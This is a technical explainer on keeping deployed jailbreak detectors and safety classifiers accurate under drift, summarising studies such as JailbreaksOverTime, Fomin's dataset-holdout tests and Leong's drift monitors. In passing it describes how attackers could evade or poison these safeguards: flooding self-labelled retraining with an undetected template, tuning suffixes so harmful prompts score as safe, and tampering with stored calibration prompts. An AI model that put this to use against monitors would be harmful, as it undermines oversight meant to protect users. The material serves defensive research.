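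A stricter method is to leave out a whole dataset. The researcher trains the detector on all the other datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Ordinary cross-validation splits up individual prompts instead, so prompts from the same dataset appear in both training and testing.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared ordinary cross-validation with leaving out whole datasets, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The detectors were linear probes on the internal activations of four language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

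The datasets make the ordinary test too easy. Six of them contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a detector that recognises which dataset a prompt comes from can often classify it correctly. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations, and it was right 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell on datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%.

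A threshold can also fail on a dataset left out of training. Fomin left out one dataset at a time and measured the probe's false positive rate on it at a threshold of 0.5. The rate was 0.4% on Dolly and 17.4% on emails from the energy company Enron. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset. An operator can check for this problem by setting the threshold on benign prompts from the training datasets, then measuring both error rates on the dataset left out. Biswas ran a simpler version of this check, using one dataset to set the threshold and no retraining.

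Leaving a type of attack out of the training data can have a similar effect. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), accuracy was 100% on randomly chosen test prompts and 75.5% when most of the test attacks were of three types missing from the training data. The random test was especially easy because 70% of its prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

Developers' own figures need the same caution. Meta reported that its first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. On the data in *PromptShield*, it caught 12.8% with a threshold that kept the FPR to 1%.

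The result of leaving out a dataset depends on which others remain. If two datasets come from the same generator, leaving out one tests very little. If none of the datasets resembles an operator's traffic, the measured error rates may be too high or too low. Fomin also warns that the method measures how a detector performs on unfamiliar data, not against an attacker trying to evade it.

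## JailbreaksOverTime: retraining a detector week by week

Leaving a dataset out of training is one way to imitate new attacks. If the prompts are dated, researchers can instead train a detector on early prompts and test it on later ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues did this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (April 2025), using prompts from late February to late December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed a growing share of jailbreaks as the year went on. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, prevented nearly all of this increase.

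### Ten months of dated prompts

The dataset has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. All the jailbreaks are universal, meaning each combines a reusable template, such as a role-play, with an interchangeable harmful request.

The researchers used votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated templates, to simulate about 3,000 of the jailbreaks. They took vote counts for 76 templates from archived copies of the site and drew ten templates at random for each day. About half of the draws favoured templates with the most net votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured templates gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. The dates therefore show when a template was popular on the site, not when somebody sent that prompt to a chatbot.

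Most of the other 900 came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Piet and colleagues found its labels too unreliable for training, so they sorted the prompts again, partly by keyword and partly by hand, and kept about a third.

The benign prompts came from WildChat. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers had Mistral answer every prompt and ran the answers through OpenAI's Moderation API. They read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers the API flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. A jailbreak that Mistral refused would have kept its benign label. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about 20 benign prompts can score above the threshold, so a handful of mislabeled jailbreaks could make the detectors look worse than they are.

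### Scoring each week with the previous week's detector

The detector is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. It is first trained on a month of human-labelled prompts. Each week's detector scores the following week's prompts, which are then added to the training data for the next detector.

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | Missed per 1,000 | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
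| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 20 | 95.8% | 42 |
| Retrained weekly with true labels | 99.8% | 2 | 99.7% | 3 |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 99.8% | 2 | 99.7% | 3 |

The researchers repeated these tests with ten random seeds. The fixed detector's TPR has a margin of ±2 percentage points, so at a 1% FPR its range includes the retrained detectors' 99.8%. At a 0.1% FPR, the top of its range is 97.8%, and the benefit of retraining is clearer.

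The fixed detector's average doesn't show its decline over time. At an FPR of 0.1%, it went from missing 2 jailbreaks per 1,000 to missing 55 per 1,000 in the last month. The detector that retrained on its own labels missed 3 per 1,000 that month.

Like Liu's, these TPRs were measured at thresholds chosen on the test data, and Piet and colleagues don't explain how to set each week's threshold beforehand.

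### Training on the detector's own verdicts

Self-labelling replaces the human labels with three steps:

1. The current detector scores all of the week's prompts.
2. Each prompt gets the label "jailbreak" or "benign" according to its score, and the researchers treat that label as correct.
3. A new detector trains on these prompts and those from earlier weeks.

Piet and colleagues don't give the score at which the second step counts a prompt as a jailbreak. The 0.5 threshold in their paper belongs to a different detection method, described below. They also describe the training data in one place as the detector's high-confidence predictions and in another as all of the week's prompts.

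JailbreaksOverTime attributes the success to slow drift. Over ten months, 76 templates appeared on the website, an average of fewer than two a week. Most of a week's simulated jailbreaks therefore used templates the detector had already seen, and it could usually label the rest correctly because they resembled older ones.

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) explains why gradual change helps self-training. If each step is small compared with the gap between the two classes, the old classifier still labels most new examples correctly, and the next classifier can learn from those labels. The paper tests this with a classifier that identifies students' sex from dated school portraits. Its accuracy fell from 98% on the early photos to 75% on the latest ones. Self-training directly on the latest photos raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training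 through the years in between raised it to 84%.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the detector scores a new jailbreak template 0.2 and labels it "benign". The next detector learns that such prompts are harmless and scores them 0.1, so it mislabels the following week's copies too. Kumar and colleagues constructed a worst case in which a starting loss of 1% grows to at least 32% after twelve rounds, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

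Self-labelling also failed in some of the tests by Piet and colleagues. The table gives jailbreaks missed per 1,000 at an FPR of 1%.

| Model and starting data | Never retrained | Weekly, true labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one month | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama, one week | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| TinyLlama, one month | 65 | 3 | 54 |
| Llama with only its final classifier trained, one month | 36 | 1 | 44 |

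In the second and fourth rows, retraining the detector on its own labels was worse than not retraining it. Retraining on true labels worked well in every row, so the problem was the detector's labels. Using only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about raised the misses from 2 to 22 per 1,000. The researchers ran most of these tests only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

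The base rate is a bigger obstacle for most operators. Jailbreaks make up 17% of this dataset. At a TPR of 99.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts that the detector labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. On a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the same rates would produce about 100 correct "jailbreak" labels and 1,000 wrong ones, so most of the "jailbreak" examples used to train the next detector would be harmless. An operator could use a much stricter cut-off for the labels, but the study doesn't test self-labelling at a realistic base rate.

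Malware researchers have tried the same idea with mixed results. *MORPH* (2024) found that self-labelled updates lowered an older detector's F1 by 2.65%, and that adding some human labels reduced this kind of decline in the paper's own system. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) selected which self-labelled files to train on and raised accuracy by up to 12.6% over a detector that never adapted.

### Active Monitoring

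The study's second method, Active Monitoring, ignores what a jailbreak looks like and tests whether it works. It needs no training on labelled jailbreaks:

1. It ignores any prompt whose response the Moderation API considers harmless.
2. For the rest, GPT-4o-mini separates the template from the harmful request.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and has Mistral answer them.
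4. The score is the number of different harm types in the ten answers, divided by ten. The system flags the prompt at 0.5 or above, which means at least five types.

Counting types helps to exclude long prompts that produce harmful text whatever request they contain. A violent story might get ten violent answers, but they would all be of one type, so the story would score only 0.1. The 0.5 reflects the number of types, not a 50% probability.

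At an FPR of 1%, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all jailbreaks. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on unfamiliar ones. The researchers tested both methods on GCG and AutoDAN, which use software to search for text that makes a model comply.

| Attack | Active Monitoring | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
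| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

The percentages cover only attacks that produced a harmful response. The 2,800 test prompts came from only 32 AutoDAN suffixes and 24 GCG suffixes, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 2,800 independent prompts.

Flagging anything that either method flags raised the TPR on the main dataset from 99.8% to 99.9% and the FPR from 1% to 1.1%. For the service with 100 harmful exchanges a day, this would catch one more attack every ten days and add about 1,000 false flags each day. Active Monitoring is therefore more useful for showing analysts new templates to label and add to the training data than for blocking prompts.

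### Moving the threshold, refitting the scores or retraining

Retraining is the most expensive of three possible responses to drift.

| Response | What it changes | Data needed | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Which scores the system flags | Recent benign prompts | The realised FPR has left its budget |
| Refit the map from scores to probabilities | The probability attached to each score | Recent labelled prompts, harmful and benign | The ranking is still good, but the probabilities are wrong |
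| Retrain the classifier | The ranking and the scores | New training examples with labels | New attacks score no higher than benign prompts |

In the last month of JailbreaksOverTime, the fixed detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 0.1%. Loosening its threshold to an FPR of 1% would have raised that only to 97.5%, still below the 99.7% that the retrained detector caught at 0.1%. The fixed detector had become worse at ranking jailbreaks above benign prompts, and only retraining could improve the ranking, because changing the threshold leaves it the same.

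Refitting the map from scores to probabilities takes fewer resources than retraining the detector, but it can make the probabilities less accurate if the data used for refitting don't resemble later traffic. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that refitting made the probabilities worse in a third of 48 cases.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared refitting and retraining on loan data from 2007 to 2018. Their policy refits the map when drift is moderate and the probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrains when drift is severe. It cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in ranking. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as refitting, so the saving would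 differ for operators with other costs.

### A new threshold after every retraining

A retrained detector needs a new threshold even if it ranks prompts in nearly the same order as before. Training rewards the detector for scoring harmful prompts higher than benign ones, but it doesn't set which score corresponds to which FPR. The spread of the scores depends on the mix of examples, the length of training and the random starting point. Shire and Kim found that the best threshold varied widely even between training runs of the same detector.

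Suppose an operator's old detector scores 0.1% of benign prompts above 0.8, and the retrained one scores 0.1% of them above 0.3. If the threshold stays at 0.8, the new detector will miss every attack that scores between 0.3 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.3 would catch those attacks at the same 0.1% false-positive rate. If the scores had moved up instead, the old threshold would flag too many benign prompts. Self-labelling has the same problem, because a fixed cut-off for the labels can become stricter or looser with each retraining.

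*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting every new version's scores to a fixed scale. The conversion uses only benign scores, so a converted score of 0.3 always corresponds to an FPR of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Customers can keep their thresholds when the model changes. The converted scores are not probabilities, so this is not score calibration.

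Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card fraud. The original scores at false-positive rates (FPRs) of 0.1% and 0.01% were 0.0207 and 0.9993, so a raw score is a poor guide to its FPR. On transactions not used to fit the conversion, the actual FPRs were 0.1005% and 0.0093%. But the test used one detector and a random split, so it doesn't show how well the converted scores would match actual FPRs after retraining and drift.

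The conversion also needs many benign examples. Berlin estimates that keeping the realised FPR within 25% of a 0.1% target takes about 64,000 of them. JailbreaksOverTime has about 450 benign prompts per week, far too few to set that threshold from a single week. An operator can rescore older benign prompts with the new detector, but if the detector was trained on those prompts, the threshold is likely to be too low, as MTK's was.

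### Attackers who adapt to the detector

JailbreaksOverTime assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The people who wrote the templates in 2023 were trying to beat chatbots' safety training, and they kept using templates that worked. If a filter had blocked those templates, they would have had a reason to abandon them much sooner. The slow drift that makes self-labelling work may therefore depend partly on there being no filter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) stresses that attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

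The dataset may also make detection too easy. Nearly all of the jailbreaks come from two collections and nearly all of the benign prompts from a third, so a detector can do well partly by recognising the source, as Fomin found with other datasets. The study seems to have no replication or published criticism. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) has a test condition called "temporal", but it adds public jailbreaks to a stream of benign prompts at a chosen point, regardless of their dates.

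An attacker could exploit the retraining by finding a template that gets past the detector and sending it thousands of times. Self-labelling would then add every copy to the training data as a benign prompt. Piet and colleagues argue that slow drift prevents this kind of poisoning, but a deliberate attacker can control how fast the prompts drift.

Human confirmation is one protection. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model at the security company Sangfor that retrains only after staff have confirmed a new threat. Other language models then write about 4,000 labelled examples of the threat and of similar harmless requests. The researchers found that a deployed guard model tends to make the same kind of mistake throughout an unfamiliar threat, either missing most of it or blocking too much, and self-labels would do the most damage in that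 situation.

Sangfor's system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. It handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers taking over. But the process starts only after somebody has noticed and confirmed the threat.

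## Detecting when a deployed classifier needs a new threshold

An operator can monitor metrics that need no labels, such as the share of traffic the system flags, rather than wait for someone to notice a new threat. These metrics can show that something has changed, but usually not what. The right response depends on the cause, and sometimes the threshold should stay where it is.

### A flag rate that doubles

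At a threshold with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.1%, the service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, flags about 1,070 exchanges a day. If daily flags double to 2,140, any one of the changes in the last three rows could explain the increase.

| What changed | Harmful exchanges | TPR | FPR | Correct / false flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 70% | 0.10% | 70 / 1,000 | 6.5% |
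| More attacks | 1,630 | 70% | 0.10% | 1,140 / 1,000 | 53% |
| Different benign traffic | 100 | 70% | 0.21% | 70 / 2,070 | 3.3% |
| A changed model | 100 | 85% | 0.21% | 85 / 2,055 | 4.0% |

If the flag rate rises because there are more attacks, the threshold is working as intended, and raising it would let more of them through. If the rate rises because benign traffic has changed, perhaps with more chemistry questions during exams, the operator needs to reset the threshold on newer benign prompts. If it rises because an update to the model has raised its scores, it is enough to rescore the old benign prompts and reset the threshold on them.

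Labelling 100 of the flagged exchanges would turn up about 53 harmful ones if attacks had increased, and three or four otherwise. To find out whether the traffic or the model changed, the operator can then rescore a stored set of labelled benign prompts. Since the prompts are the same as before, a rise in the share above the threshold must come from the model.

A classifier's flag rate can stay steady even when it misses most attacks. If 1,000 new attacks a day all scored below the threshold, the system would still flag 1,070 exchanges, but its TPR would fall from 70% to 6%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give this as a reason not to rely on the block rate.

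### Comparing recent scores with a reference window

A flag count uses only one fact about each score, whether it reaches the threshold. The monitor that Leong tested in June 2026 uses the whole distribution. It stores a reference set of scores from normal traffic and keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores. After each new prompt, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

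D is the largest gap, over all values x, between the share of window scores and the share of reference scores that are at or below x.

For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the window scores are at or below 0.1, the gap at 0.1 is 0.30. If the gap is no wider at any other score, D is 0.30.

D varies by chance even without drift, and because it is checked after every prompt, it could cross any given level at hundreds of points in a stream. Leong therefore ran 50 streams of benign prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima. About 3% of drift-free streams should then cause an alarm. But this percentile depends on the two or three streams with the highest maxima, and the measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across four classifiers. Even those rates are rough, because the streams used to measure them came from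 the same pool of prompts as the streams used to set the level.

Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. For four of the five new kinds, the table gives the average number of new prompts before the alarm.

| Classifier | Reworded harmful requests | Singlish | Public jailbreaks | GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
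| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

All 800 streams eventually triggered an alarm. In 68 of them the alarm came before the new prompts appeared, and in 45 the matching drift-free stream also triggered one. Seven streams were in both groups. Excluding both groups leaves 694 streams with valid detections, or 86.8%.

These short delays were measured after an abrupt change, in which a mostly harmful set of prompts completely replaced benign ones. When attacks made up a constant share of the traffic, that share had to be about 20% for the KS monitor to detect them four times out of five. In the example above, attacks rise from 0.01% to 0.16% of traffic. A window of 100 scores would contain an attack only about 15% of the time, and one attack can change D by at most 0.01. The daily flag count would show the change clearly, since a count of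 1,070 normally varies by only about 33 if exchanges are independent. For detecting rare attacks, counting high scores over a lot of traffic works much better than comparing whole distributions in a small window.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is better suited to small, lasting changes because it adds up deviations from the normal level over time. In Leong's simulations, it detected a constant attack share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts.

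Monitoring a classifier's scores cannot detect attacks that score just like benign prompts. Leong tested a monitor of DeBERTa's scores on 22 harmful prompts whose suffixes an algorithm had tuned until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

### Why correlated traffic sets off alarms

An alarm level set on drift-free streams is valid only if later benign traffic varies in the same way. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Scores drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

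Prompts in real traffic are not independent. One person sends ten follow-up questions about the same novel, and a whole class asks about the same homework on the same afternoon. If a window of 100 prompts comes from ten conversations, and all the prompts in a conversation get about the same score, the window contains only about ten independent observations. The standard deviation of its average score is then about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) what it would be for 100 unrelated prompts. If the operator set the alarm level using shuffled prompts, false alarms will be far too common.

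Mixing benign traffic from several sources can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Using the mixed traffic to set the alarm level lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong recommends sampling prompts from separate conversations when traffic is correlated, and using a reference window that moves forward in time when benign traffic changes slowly. But if attacks increase slowly enough, a moving window makes the increase part of the monitor's baseline for normal traffic.

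### A test that works like a series of bets

Leong also tried a martingale test, which needs no separate alarm level for each classifier. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and works as follows:

1. For each new score, it computes a p-value, which is small if few of 500 benign reference scores are as extreme.
2. It multiplies the total by 0.3 × p^−0.7.
3. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 1,000.

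An ordinary score with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.49. A score with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5, so four in a row would raise the total from 1 to about 3,200 and trigger an alarm.

Without drift, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. Its chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. That limit holds however often the operator checks the total, which is the method's main advantage.

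The test starts a new total at every prompt and keeps the latest 50 totals so that it can detect drift that begins late. Together, these totals have at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm over 50 prompts. Leong does not prove a limit for longer streams. The 5% limit also assumes exchangeability, so it may not hold when traffic is correlated.

The same settings gave false-alarm rates of 0% to 1% for all four classifiers, though on streams drawn from the reference scores themselves. The test was less sensitive than the KS monitor in some cases. When attacks made up 20% of the traffic, it flagged 13% of the Llama Guard streams, while the KS monitor flagged 97%.

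### Conformal adaptation after an alarm

Leong next adjusted the classifier's decisions after an alarm without collecting new labels. The method, a form of conformal prediction, replaces the single threshold with a cut-off on how badly each possible label fits a prompt. If a prompt's harm score is 0.1, the misfit is 0.1 for "benign" and 0.9 for "harmful".

To set the cut-off, the method computes the misfit of the true label for each example in a labelled set and takes a value that about 90% of these misfits don't exceed. If the cut-off is 0.2, only "benign" fits a prompt that scores 0.1 well enough, and only "harmful" fits one that scores 0.9 well enough. Neither label fits a prompt that scores 0.5 well enough, so the system makes no decision, and the operator could send the prompt to a reviewer.

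After an alarm, the method gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic and recomputes the cut-off. If those examples have larger misfits, the cut-off might rise to 0.95. Both labels then fit a prompt that scores 0.1, so the system no longer decides that prompt either. This adaptation can therefore remove errors simply because the system decides fewer cases.

In the table, an error means that the system ruled out the true label. The target was 10%.

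| Classifier | Before drift | Jailbreaks: old / new cut-off | Reworded requests: old / new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9% | 17.5% / 1.5% | 60.5% / 21.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 12% | 21% / 19% | 63.5% / 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11% | 46% / 44% | 82.5% / 81% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.5% | 31% / 23.5% | 81% / 80.5% |

The adaptation helped DeBERTa a lot and the other three classifiers little. It weights the labelled examples by training a small model to tell them from the new traffic, using their embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier computes to represent each text. With 768 to 4,096 numbers per text, that model could separate the two groups perfectly for the other three classifiers. Every labelled example then got the lowest allowed weight, and equal weights barely change the cut-off. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers lowered the error rate on jailbreaks to 11.5% for Llama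 Guard and 10.5% for ShieldGemma.

Even the good results are hard to interpret, because Leong did not measure how many prompts the system left undecided. DeBERTa's 1.5% could mean that reviewers would have to read nearly everything. The labelled examples were also all benign and the new prompts all harmful, so the test measured a change in the kind of prompt as well as in the wording. The method also aims at an overall error rate and does not control the FPR, which is a drawback for an operator with a false-positive budget.

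### When the model underneath changes

Some harm classifiers are just a set of weights applied to another model's embeddings. Suppose a text's embedding is (2, 1), and the classifier subtracts the second number from the first and flags anything above zero. The text scores 1 and is flagged. If an update to the embedding model changes the embedding to (1, 2), the same text scores −1 and gets through, even though the classifier's weights haven't changed.

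In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to an embedding model. They computed embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with two Qwen models and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. They then altered the test embeddings by adding random noise, shifting them all in one direction or rotating them, and left the classifier unchanged. AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 before the alterations. It fell by less than 5% when the drift setting was below 0.01, but at 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than chance.

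The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, while its accuracy dropped to 52%. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. An operator could easily detect a 12-point fall in average confidence in a large volume of traffic, but might mistake it for a modest decline in performance when the classifier had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the collapse as happening at a drift of 1% to 2%, or about one degree. Their formula for random noise gives a very different size. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is

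0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

The original embedding has a length of 1, so the noise is about 60% as long as the embedding and turns it by roughly 31 degrees.

The result for drift in one direction is also puzzling. Adding the same small vector to every embedding changes every score by nearly the same amount, which should barely affect AUROC. But the paper reports that AUROC fell to near chance, so its code may not match its formula. According to an appendix, real updates may produce different kinds of drift.

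In tests, real updates damaged the ranking much less. Duan (2026, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*) froze linear probes on two models and then changed the models. Storing a model's parameters at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, but pushed AUROC below 0.70 in only 14%.

A probe can rank inputs about as well as before and still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for an FPR of 1% and kept them while replacing the underlying model with a later public version. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 tests, but the FPR at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one.

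The largest increase in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. A later update to the instruction-following model instead lowered the TPR from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973 in that update, and an operator who checked only AUROC would have approved both changes.

In nine of the tests, Shire and Kim corrected the FPR by rescoring 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target each time, but it did not always restore detection. For the first Mistral update, the TPR was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. If the operator has kept the labelled training texts, retraining the probe on the new model takes little compute and is usually preferable, according to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026).

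Counting how many stored prompts reach the old threshold gives a better alarm than running a KS test on their scores. Across probes at different depths of the models, the KS test detected 97% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, but it raised a false alarm in 46% of the other cases. The count detected 94%, with false alarms in 11%. The KS test raises more false alarms because it responds to any change in the scores, and most of the scores are far from the threshold.

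An operator has to protect the stored set from tampering. If an attacker gets ten harmful prompts with very high scores into a set of 1,000, those prompts use up the entire 1% false-positive budget, and the new threshold ends up above every benign prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's tests, probes with thresholds set this way caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### From an alarm to an accepted update

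Stored prompts are of little use when the traffic has changed, because they represent the old traffic. The operator then needs new labels and a way to decide whether an update based on them is good enough to deploy. Sandoval and Topcu tested a full maintenance loop of this kind in August 2026.

Their system adds two probes to Llama Guard 3. The probes read its internal state and estimate how likely each verdict is to agree with the operator's written policy. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and the other "unsafe" ones, and the system reverses any verdict with an estimate below 50%. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, applied the policy to provide the labels. The loop has six steps:

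1. A CUSUM monitor raises an alarm when low estimates become more common than in normal traffic.
2. The operator labels 300 new items with the same share of attacks as the traffic at the time of the alarm.
3. The system refits the probes, using half of those labels to train them and half to calibrate their estimates.
4. It tests the new probes on another 300 labelled items that it has not used for fitting. They pass if the TPR is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the drift and the FPR at most 5 points above.
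5. If they fail, the operator labels 300 more items and tries again, up to four times in all.
6. If the fourth attempt fails, the operator fine-tunes Llama Guard itself.

To test the monitor, the researchers added prompts and responses from one new category of harm at a time, raising its share of the traffic steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5% and about 420 items of the new kind had arrived. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without drift. A KS monitor on Llama Guard's ordinary scores also detected the drift in all 100 runs, slightly later, at a share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms.

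In a separate set of 100 episodes, refitting the probes was enough in 79, and in 64 of those the first attempt passed. The median number of labels used was 600, including the 300 for the test, and the maximum was 1,500. When the researchers allowed as many labels as the data could supply, up to 3,720, refitting was enough in 87 episodes.

The 79 successes probably overstate how much the updates helped. The TPR improved in only 44 of them, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. Sandoval and Topcu give the pass mark for one episode, which required a TPR of at least 76.1%. The old probes' median TPR in the successful episodes was 79.2%, so many of these probes might have passed that part of the test without an update.

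The researchers tried fine-tuning Llama Guard in one episode. Fine-tuning alone raised its TPR from 76% to 83%, but also raised its FPR from 4.7% to 7.5%, and the FPR exceeded the limit in four of five training runs. With newly fitted probes added, all five runs passed a test on 2,820 items. The original Llama Guard with refitted probes also passed, although it had failed an earlier test on 300 items. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

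The small test set explains the reversal. One such set of 300 items contained 47 harmful ones, so each miss changed the TPR by 2.1 points, and a single item could decide the result. The tolerance is also far too loose for a busy service, because an FPR of 1.9% before the drift could rise to 6.9% and still pass. At a million benign exchanges a day, that increase would produce 50,000 more false flags daily.

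An operator could use the same steps, with stricter limits, to approve a new threshold. The operator would set the threshold on one part of the new benign traffic and measure the false positive rate on another. Checking that the rate stays within 0.1% takes thousands of items.

After each successful repair, the loop adds the new category to what the monitor treats as normal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns this way, and two ended with a category that triggered no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% and 54% of the "normal" traffic in those two sequences. Audits happened only after an alarm, so nobody would have known how much harm was getting through.

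### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

Auditing without waiting for an alarm would help, but on live traffic it would require far more than 300 labels. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no harmful exchanges.

Labelling only the flagged exchanges takes much less work and gives the precision, but not the TPR, because the misses are all among the unflagged exchanges. In the example service, the classifier flags 70 of the 100 harmful exchanges. The other 30 are among 998,930 unflagged exchanges, about one in 33,000, so finding ten of them by random sampling would take about 333,000 labels.

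With a smaller sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges, the operator has a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with up to about 300 misses a day, so the TPR could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

Estimating the number of misses takes fewer labels if more of the labelling goes to exchanges that are likely to be misses. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides items into groups, labels more of those where errors are likely, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 20 of the 30 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged exchanges with the highest scores. Labelling a random half of that group would find about ten, and counting each one twice gives an estimate of about 20.

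The other ten misses are among nearly 989,000 exchanges with lower scores. A reviewer who labelled 5,000 of those would probably find no misses, and could conclude only that the 989,000 contain fewer than about 600. Uneven sampling therefore works well for finding misses that score just below the threshold, but badly for finding attacks like those in Biswas's tests, which scored close to zero.

A second classifier can help find those misses. Leong asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 49 harmful prompts with suffixes that had brought DeBERTa's score below 0.5. GPT-4o-mini flagged 84% of them and 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. At those rates, it would flag about 25 of the 30 misses in the example, along with 7,000 harmless exchanges. A reviewer would then find one miss per 280 labels instead of one per 33,000, and running the model on a million prompts would cost about $33 at the prices Leong reports.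 The 84% applies to one kind of attack on one classifier, though, and this method can't find anything that both models miss.

The people or models labelling the content also make mistakes, and when harms are rare, their false positives matter most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the example, only 0.003% of unflagged exchanges are harmful, so a labeller with the same error rate who read all of them would mark about 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful, compared with 30 real misses. The operator would have to recheck every apparent miss before using it to estimate the TPR.
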